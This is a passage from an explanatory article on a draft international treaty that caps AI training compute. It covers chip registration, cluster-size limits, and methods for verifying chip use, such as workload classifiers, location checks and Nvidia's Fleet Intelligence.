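Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the first limit allows. Even DeepSeek-V3, an efficient Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times as much as the limit. The treaty would therefore end frontier training at its current scale as well as prevent further growth. The largest training run over the internet so far, Covenant-72B, used about half the limit, so its developers could repeat it, but only with the inspectors' approval.

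By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop people from using these models. The stricter limit on further training is meant to stop people from making large changes to them.

### New chips under the treaty

Chip production would continue under the draft, but inspectors would track every AI chip from the factory to a registered site. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally sell chips to one another, but sales to non-members would normally be refused. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent even between members, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Council could limit annual production to replacements for ageing chips and modest growth. A separate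 article would ban research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, describes a simpler arrangement in which factories stop making AI chips and governments monitor the existing ones. Scher and colleagues also discuss that option, in case smuggling proved impossible to prevent. They chose to allow production because new chips could do much useful work unrelated to training larger models.

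Either version would need rules for old chips. The draft treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and it bans salvaging parts from the chip without their permission. Owners would often have to combine working parts from several damaged servers, so they would lose more of their fleets to ageing if inspectors were slow to give permission.

### Why the cap has to cover chips already sold

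Monitoring only new chips would be much easier, since they come from a few factories. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. At recent growth rates, that share would soon fall below half, as chips made in the next two years came to outnumber all earlier ones.

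The numbers support covering existing chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, Colossus 1 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a quarter. A single rack of 72 GB200 chips, about 182 H100e, would take 80 days. The world had an estimated 42 million H100e in late 2026. A cap that covered only new chips would not stop the owner of a fairly modern rack from reaching 10^24 FLOP.

Waiting for old chips to wear out wouldn't solve the problem either. Even if 9 per cent failed each year, about 16 million of those 42 million H100e would still work after ten years.

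The draft also rejects a voluntary register. Some owners would refuse to join, and each government would suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors couldn't check what a chip was doing if they didn't know where it was.

### Bringing existing chips into monitored sites

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find all its clusters above 16 H100e, place them in declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Countries would update it every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

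Most of the hardware would stay where it is. A large data centre could remain privately owned and keep serving users, with inspectors and monitoring equipment on site. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would generally have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could encourage this by subsidising electricity or buying the chips, including broken ones.

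An appendix sets out the order in which authorities would find the clusters. The times in the second column assume 40 per cent utilisation.

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Authorities find it by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3.5 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.5 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 15 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 146 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2.5 years | Year 2 |
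| 1 H100e | 40 years | Never |

This order makes sense because the largest clusters could break the cap soonest and are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that most of the world's chips would be registered within days. But the treaty's text and its appendix set conflicting deadlines. The text gives countries 120 days to register everything above 16 H100e, while the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e. A country that followed the appendix would be in breach for most of those two years.

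Before the treaty's first day, governments would also need to have started tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e, trained inspectors, and prepared sites for the chips that had to move. Otherwise, owners would have time to hide chips during negotiations.

Registering a chip doesn't reveal what it is computing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most technical checks still needed years of development, though inspectors with physical access often wouldn't need them.

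### The arithmetic behind 16 H100e

The cluster limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile on hardware that nobody monitors. For 16 H100e at 40 per cent utilisation, the time needed to reach the cap is

10^24 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.9 × 10^7 seconds, or about 2.5 years

Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, and calculate that the run would take two years. Frontier runs seldom last more than one year. The calculation uses 8-bit arithmetic, and with 16-bit arithmetic the run would take about five years.

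The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in nine days, so its owner could easily do a training run that the treaty requires them to report. The draft leaves this possible because models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

The limit on further training is more of a problem because it is 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main cap, and an unregistered cluster would pass it in about three months. Someone could therefore download a strong existing model and train it further than the treaty allows, on hardware that nobody had to register. For passing this limit to take 2.5 years as well, the treaty would have to lower the cluster limit to below two H100e.

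Owners could also split a large run among many small clusters. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they share a building, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one task. It also limits an unregistered cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, because each group of chips in low-communication training usually needs a complete copy of the model. Research on decentralised training is banned too. These rules make splitting illegal, but inspectors would struggle to detect it. A hundred unregistered clusters of 16 H100e could together reach 10^24 FLOP in nine days if they lost nothing to slow connections, or in about three weeks with the losses Epoch AI estimates.

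### Who would have to register

In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Few private individuals own that much hardware, and a few old games consoles would not reach the limit.

Second-hand hardware weakens this reassurance. The draft measures speed in operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each, so an old V100 counts as about an eighth of an H100. The cluster of 128 used V100s that Cao and colleagues built would come to just over 16 H100e and also exceed the memory limit. It would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, which a hobbyist or small company could afford, but it would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

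A lower limit gives more protection but affects many more people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres using more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100e. These counts include data centres that do no AI work, but inspectors might have to visit many of those to rule them out. A cluster of 16 H100e fits in an ordinary office or laboratory, and there is no good count of how many such clusters exist.

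Finding the owners also gets harder. Public information links over three quarters of the world's AI chips to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. If these were H100s and all in one place, they could train a model with ten times Grok 4's compute in 100 days, but they are probably spread among thousands of owners. The paper concludes that searches should find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more but become much less reliable below that size, and a determined government might be able to hide even a larger site. Scher and colleagues are similarly doubtful about finding clusters under 100 H100e. Their limit of 16 is a compromise between what they would like to monitor and what they think governments could find.

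### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

The treaty's limits would allow more capable models each year if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after five years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, about half of what Grok 4 used.

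Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would have to lower the cluster limit with it. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. MIRI puts most consumer computers at between a tenth and a third of an H100, so the limit would reach ordinary home machines in about three and a half to five years. At the slower rate of 1.5-fold a year, the pessimistic reading of Gundlach and colleagues' results, the limit would take almost seven years to fall to one H100.

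This is why the treaty's most controversial part bans research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But without the ban, they argue, governments would eventually have to monitor people's home computers, which they regard as immoral and perhaps impossible. The list of approved techniques has the same purpose, because an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

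Such a ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on hardware, since developing a new idea may take only a few people and a small computer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds are critical to frontier development, which might make interviews and job monitoring feasible. They are less confident about detecting small groups that pursue entirely different approaches to AI. If the ban only slowed research, the cluster limit would still have to fall, but at a later date.

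Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that regulators run a broad set of tests on new models and lower the training threshold accordingly if one matches the performance of earlier models with less compute. That seems sensible, but it doesn't help inspectors find the smaller clusters that would then matter.

### Legal thresholds and other proposals

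Existing laws use compute thresholds for a different purpose, to help decide which developers must manage and report risks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

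Neither law limits the size of a training run. Because they regulate models and developers, they don't require anyone to know where the chips are. A developer can do ever larger runs in its existing data centres as long as it meets the duties that come with them. By 2025, about 30 models had exceeded the European threshold.

Other campaigners and researchers have also proposed limits, which Koopmanschap and Barten collected in 2026. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, both allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's draft does. Both also limit hardware speed, and the table converts those limits to H100e at 8-bit speed.

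| Law or proposal | Duties or approval from | Training forbidden above | Hardware overseen from | Hardware forbidden above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No limit | None | No limit |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | No limit | None | No limit |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100e | No limit if monitored |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
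| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 50 H100e | About 5,000 H100e |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 500 H100e | About 50,000 H100e |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they passed that limit around the end of 2025, so even the highest of these caps would now require developers to train smaller models than they otherwise could.

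Limits on hardware can constrain a developer more than limits on training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 5,000 H100e produce about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a developer confined to one such cluster would need almost eight years to reach the 10^27 FLOP that *A Narrow Path* permits. Colossus 2 is about 300 times the size of such a cluster. If the hardware limit applied to whole sites, owners would have to break up the largest data centres, whereas MIRI's draft leaves them intact under supervision. *Keep the Future Human* proposes institutions more like those in MIRI's draft. It also starts with an agreement between the United States and China, and creates an agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve.

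### Lost value and the risk of a sudden exit

An obvious objection to the treaty is its cost. The world has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips, and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, most of which the treaty would forbid. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would hurt industry and financial markets and would mean giving up some useful abilities of future AI.

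They reply that the chips could continue to run existing models, and that the inspectorate could approve larger runs for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other narrow uses. Owners would probably move chips from training to serving users, which would make today's models cheaper to run. A shortage of new chips might lead developers to do the opposite. Arms treaties have imposed heavier losses than this. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

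This reply holds only if inspectors can tell inference from training. Where they can't, the draft requires owners to switch the chips off. The loss could therefore be much larger while methods for distinguishing the two are still being developed.

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the treaty leaves too much working hardware in place. If a country expelled the inspectors and used a site like Colossus 2 to train one model, it could match Grok 4's training compute in under a week. A country that leaves lawfully must give a year's notice and remove or disable its covered clusters, but one that has decided to build superintelligence has little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues concede that if the chips and factories were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They judge that the benefits of keeping the chips are worth the risk, and mention switches that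 would let each side disable the other's clusters.

The critics seem to have the better argument here, at least if one accepts MIRI's view of the danger, because a treaty that keeps millions of chips ready for use relies on other governments to react within days.

### States that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next might need a couple of years to catch up. They expect the two powers to persuade most other countries to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI hardware, and by threatening sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises sabotage or military strikes on data centres being used to develop superintelligence, whether or not the host country has signed.

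Refusing to sell chips to non-members would not affect the chips they already have. A country with 100,000 H100e, about 0.25% of the world's stock, could carry out a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days without importing anything. Only pressure or force could stop it. The draft notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan makes most of the chips but couldn't easily sign the treaty, so the draft suggests an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

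### Concentration of power

The treaty would give governments registers of computers and researchers and the power to stop research. It would also give two countries control of the rules. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Executive Council could ignore them and adopt its own.

Scher and colleagues argue that an unrestricted race is worse. A company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it, with few ways for anyone else to resist them. They also say that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse. The comparison is persuasive if you expect superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that will see surveillance as a certain harm accepted to prevent a speculative dictatorship. The two-country Council also makes the previous problem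 worse, because a middle-sized power has less reason to join a system it can't influence.

### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In May 2026 MIRI still treated the lack of political will as a common objection and named no government that had endorsed the draft. It answered that political will is often absent "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near-disaster or public pressure could quickly change governments' minds.

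MIRI doesn't expect the two powers to adopt the whole treaty at once. It describes a path in which they first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each begins to track chips at home. They then exchange information about their most important systems and warn each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, instead advises against smaller first steps that would let AI research continue for now, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control.

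The treaty would become harder to implement the longer it is delayed. At recent growth rates, the stock of chips to register more than doubles every year. Scher and colleagues chose to control training and leave inference mostly alone because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Models have become much more capable since then. If existing models can do a large part of that research, inspectors would have to monitor what every large cluster is used for, including clusters that never train models.

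The American rental rule of November 2026 is the existing measure closest to the treaty, because it covers chips already installed abroad. But its threshold is almost 50 times the treaty's, and it is meant to keep compute from China, whose cooperation the treaty would need. It also excludes data centres inside the United States, although American companies own most of the chips a register would have to list.

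## Checking how chips already sold are used

A limit on training with existing hardware only works if inspectors can find the chips, tell what they are doing and respond when someone breaks the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements and asked how small a site could be before each measure failed. They think hidden chips are the hardest problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 measures by how close they are to practical use, and worries more about the technology for checking what chips compute.

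### Finding the chips

In countries that had joined an agreement, owners would declare most of their chips, and inspectors could count them on site. Undeclared chips would be harder to find. Border posts can detect the radiation from nuclear material, as Ansari points out, but chips give off nothing comparable. Inspectors could instead look for undeclared chips through sales records, since every chip was sold by someone.

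Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Chinese owners held 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown buyers held 3.4 million. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always show where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covered sites with only about 15 per cent of the chips, although its researchers had looked for just the largest sites.

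Checking is easier because a few companies own most of the hardware. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the US government could require them to report where it is. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips use, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they don't cover chips that an owner keeps for its own use.

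A registry would combine such information into one list, with a serial number for each chip and a new entry whenever a chip moves. New chips are easy to add because few factories make them, but for old ones someone has to go into the building where they are kept and read the labels. The United States briefly had something close to a partial registry. An executive order of October 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters that had fast networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

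Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because low-communication training could let several modest sites train a model together. Searches would still be necessary to find chips that went missing before tracking began.

The most useful outward sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of three sizes of site with how long each would take, at 40 per cent utilisation, to reach the draft treaty's cap or match Grok 4's training compute.

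| Site | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 1.5 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 15 days | 20 years |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 146 days | 200 years |

A site of 10,000 H100e stands out because it needs industrial cooling but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site of 1,000 H100e looks like many other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. Four sites is a small sample, but the result fits what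 is known about cooling equipment.

Satellites detect the effects of power use, and newer chips do more computation with the same power. At the wattages Epoch AI uses, 10 megawatts can run about 6,900 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 12,100 H100s. An inconspicuous building will therefore be able to hold more compute with each generation of chips.

Electricity records can provide a second clue, since data centres draw a high and steady load day and night. But smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Utilities also have to agree to share their records. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, including an underground one, but only from close by.

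Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites cannot detect. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, and both have plenty of precedent in arms control. Both methods are less useful at small sites, where fewer people know what is going on.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that their limit of 10,000 H100e for reliable searches comes from a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They can't rule out secret sites of up to 100,000 H100e where a government is hiding its hardware.

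### A few large sites and many small ones

How much of this work a cap requires depends on its level. Koopmanschap and Barten cite upper estimates of 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, including 1,325 above 10 megawatts. If each of the 28,675 smaller ones held 100 H100e, together they would have 2.9 million H100e, about 7 per cent of the estimated world stock in late 2026, and the large sites would have nearly all the rest.

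If one team of inspectors can check one site per working day, or 250 a year, six teams could visit every large site once a year. The small sites would need another 115 teams. Inspectors would therefore have to do about 20 times as much work to cover the last 7 per cent of the compute. (The real distribution is less tidy, since many small data centres have no AI chips and some have thousands.)

The extra teams would be necessary under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a site with 100 H100e could break that cap in five months. If the cap were instead set at the compute used to train Grok 4, a site that size would need 200 years to reach it, so inspectors could ignore such sites unless many of them were training one model together.

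### Telling inference from training

Most of the large sites would have permission to run existing models, so inspectors would have to check whether the owners had redirected some of the chips to training.

To an observer who can't inspect the software, pretraining usually appears as steady, high power use and heavy traffic among thousands of chips, whereas inference chips send out mostly text and are busier when customers are awake. According to Ansari, classifiers using measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

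If a data centre runs 10,000 permitted jobs a month and the classifier gets 5 per cent of them wrong, inspectors have 500 false alarms to investigate. The tests used ordinary workloads, and nobody has systematically tested classifiers against an owner trying to deceive them. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify workloads if a determined government is hiding them, though it would be easier if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what each permitted job looks like. For now, classifiers seem good enough to help inspectors decide where to look, but not to prove a breach.

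Inspectors with physical access could instead make training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Suppose such a group writes 100,000 tokens a second for its users, at about four bytes per token. That takes only 3.2 megabits a second. To exchange 32-bit updates for a model with 100 billion parameters over the same connection would take

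100 × 10^9 × 32 / (3.2 × 10^6) = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Ordinary training needs such an exchange after every step. Scher and Thiergart think this limit needs only small changes to existing equipment and wouldn't require inspectors to see anyone's code. Inspectors would have to check the cables and keep monitoring them. Of the measures, this one most directly prevents owners from redirecting inference chips to pretraining.

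Low-communication training methods and reinforcement learning both make it harder to use network traffic to detect training. In reinforcement learning, a group of chips that generates attempts for a model to learn from may have much the same traffic as a group serving customers. Inspectors might have to look for the training step that uses those attempts, or examine who receives the generated text.

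### Accounting for chip time

Another approach starts from the owner's records. The owner declares what every chip did, inspectors check the declarations, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run. The largest share of a site's work that can safely remain unexplained is

cap / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time)

At 40 per cent utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100e performs about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, its owner can leave only 0.4 per cent unexplained. Colossus 2 performs about 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, so the share falls to 0.003 per cent. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, Colossus 2 could leave 2.7 per cent unexplained, which seems much more achievable. (Unexplained time scattered over a year might be useless for a single run, so these requirements are stricter than necessary.)

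Inspectors can check declarations by running part of the work again. They choose pieces at random, repeat the calculations on other chips and compare the results. If a share *p* of the declared work is false and they repeat *n* pieces of equal size, the chance that they catch at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Inspectors would have to repeat about 110 pieces of the declared computation to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration that hides 10^27 FLOP at Colossus 2. To catch one that hides 10^24 FLOP, they would have to repeat about 110,000. These figures assume that repeating a falsely declared piece always exposes it. Finding somewhere to run the samples is a greater obstacle. Developers won't hand over their code and models unless they trust the place that receives them, and Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that rival governments both trust "a tall order".

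Proof-of-training records would apply the same idea to a whole training run. The developer saves the model's parameters at intervals and records the data used between them. An inspector repeats the training between two consecutive snapshots and checks that the result matches. Ansari describes a version by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which the chip's firmware also periodically stores a short digital fingerprint of the parameters, so that inspectors can compare a sample of chips with the developer's account.

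Such records can show that a declared run matched the developer's description, but inspectors would still need a full account of the chips' time to detect undeclared runs. Ansari says that existing protocols rely on rules of thumb, without a proof of security, and that none is ready for frontier training.

### Controls built into chips

Controls inside the chip would reduce the need for inspectors. Some designs count the operations a chip performs. Others require a licence, and when it expires the chip slows to perhaps 1 per cent of its speed or stops. One design spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand locks would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion.

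These locks have to be built into the chip at the factory. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If production continues and the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will be about 2 per cent of the total after four years. There would still be millions of them, and a limit on training has to cover them too. If production stopped altogether, no chips with the new controls would be made, and inspectors would have to rely on what they could add to existing chips or measure from outside.

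Some chips already have features that could help monitor their use. The H100 contains counters for its operations and data traffic, and it checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature. Nvidia could in principle build on these features with a firmware update. However, engineers designed the counters to find faults and the security features to separate customers who share a machine. Neither was designed to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari considers adapted counters suitable for cooperative domestic companies but too weak for a treaty.

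Stronger protection for existing chips would have to come from external equipment. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits next to an AI chip, observes what goes in and out, and disables the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024 they thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to chips already in use. By April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had built such a device or tested one against physical attack. Installing the devices would be easier than developing them. Twenty million chips, at eight per server, would fill 2.5 million servers, and at an hour per server, installation would take about 1,250 person-years.

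No device will be completely secure when its owner has years to study it. Ansari argues that a device only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, and to leave evidence that inspectors can find if a government cheats.

The table gives Ansari's ratings for the measures that matter most here. Ansari bases them on published work, not a survey of experts. The last column follows from how each measure works.

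| Measure | Readiness | Use on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Yes |
| Cloud companies' records | Usable now | Rented chips only |
| Workload classification | Usable now if owners cooperate | Yes |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Yes |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering | Yes, once someone has found them |
| Location checks by software | Needs engineering | Chips with suitable security features |
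| Proof-of-training records | Needs research | Possibly, through firmware |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Partly, through existing counters |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research | No |
| Approval of each run by several governments | Speculative | No |

Ansari concludes from the full list that the measures a treaty needs most are the least developed. Physical inspection is an exception, which Ansari rates as both usable now and well suited to a treaty. Inspection takes a lot of labour and can't monitor every chip continuously, but Ansari's rating supports Scher and Thiergart's view that governments willing to let inspectors in could begin without most of the missing technology.

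Some chips will be impossible to check, because they are too old, lack security features or do work that inspectors can't identify. Their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. That is much easier than checking what a running chip computes, since a chip that is off draws no power, and a data centre can cut the supply to a whole hall from one place. If age is the only problem, this need not remove much computing power. The chips sold in 2022 and 2023 that Epoch AI counted come to about 1.6 million H100e, less than 4 per cent of the stock in late 2026.

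### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Governments have made the most progress on locating chips. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays also slow replies. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method depends on the key staying secret, so Scher and Thiergart want better security in the chips before governments rely on it.

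The Chip Security Act, which American lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require something like this for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing anonymous sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that year's defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

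The act demands less than its reputation as a chip-tracking law suggests. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply, and expects the Commerce Department to need ten more employees. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the department a year to require a mechanism of this kind. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, and that the department is allowed but not required to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Both objections seem fair, and such a record would be the beginning of a registry.

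The committee's text applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It doesn't cover chips that stay in American data centres, or chips already abroad that don't change hands. The act could help against smuggling but would leave most of the existing stock unchecked.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about Foster's account.

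Nvidia's next announcement supports Foster. On 30 November, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify the chips' location and identity. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites.

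Fleet Intelligence is a working example of a check added to servers already in use. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin series, but can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only for Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia has given no deadline and hasn't said exactly how it will verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has also announced no penalties. The chips Fleet Intelligence monitors are probably less than 1 per cent of all AI chips sold, and chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei would need other software. Above all, knowing a chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a model or who is renting it.

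### Responding to a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends when inspectors detect a violation. The possible response depends on how long the forbidden run takes. Colossus 1 would pass 10^24 FLOP in just over an hour, before any council could meet. Enforcing a cap that low at such a large site therefore requires preventing the run, through network limits or inspectors who can cut the power themselves. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would leave time to investigate an alarm before shutting anything down, since even Colossus 2 would need almost ten days to reach it.

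Where a government cooperates, the means to enforce limits on chip use already exist. A cloud company can suspend a customer, a regulator can fine an owner, and a utility can disconnect a building. But stopping the chips doesn't undo a finished training run, because anyone with the model's parameters can copy them. Scher and Thiergart suggest security that keeps parameters from leaving a monitored data centre. They propose it for monitoring inference, but it would also limit the damage from a breach.

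A government that breaks the rules itself is much harder to stop. Outsiders could remotely disable chips that need a renewable licence, but few countries would want to depend on hardware that a rival could switch off. Some designs would require several governments to agree before the chips could be disabled. Ansari says nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency can't shut down a country's reactors from abroad. The remaining responses are diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, in MIRI's draft, force.

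### Whether present tools are enough

Compute policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about distributed training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies can carry out a frontier run, so a government has few to watch. Anyone else would have to spend millions or billions on new sites, buy scarce chips and connect the sites with fibre, which would be hard to hide. If cloud companies shared information, they could also notice a customer splitting one run among several of them.

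Kryś and colleagues are more worried, because low-communication methods make it easier to split a training run into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold, and cloud companies' checks on customers are not improving fast enough to keep up. There is also no obvious way to shut down a network without a central coordinator, because training can continue when some machines leave. Ansari cites a harsher critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require controlling all distributed computing.

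The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are discussing different training runs. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead and think export controls will remain useful. Heim and Pilz were talking about frontier models, and the largest training run over the internet so far used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. But it also reached half of MIRI's cap, with no more than 20 groups of chips at a time.

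Spreading a run across more sites also makes it harder to keep secret. With 1,000 H100e per site and 40 per cent utilisation, an owner would need about 220 hidden sites to match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days, if low-communication training wasted two thirds of the compute. If each site independently had a 1 per cent chance of discovery during the run, the chance that all 220 stayed secret would be 0.99^220, or about 11 per cent. A single site could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 15 days, with a 99 per cent chance of staying secret. Present tools therefore seem adequate for enforcing a cap near the 2025 frontier, at least among companies whose governments want to enforce it, but inadequate for enforcing MIRI's cap.

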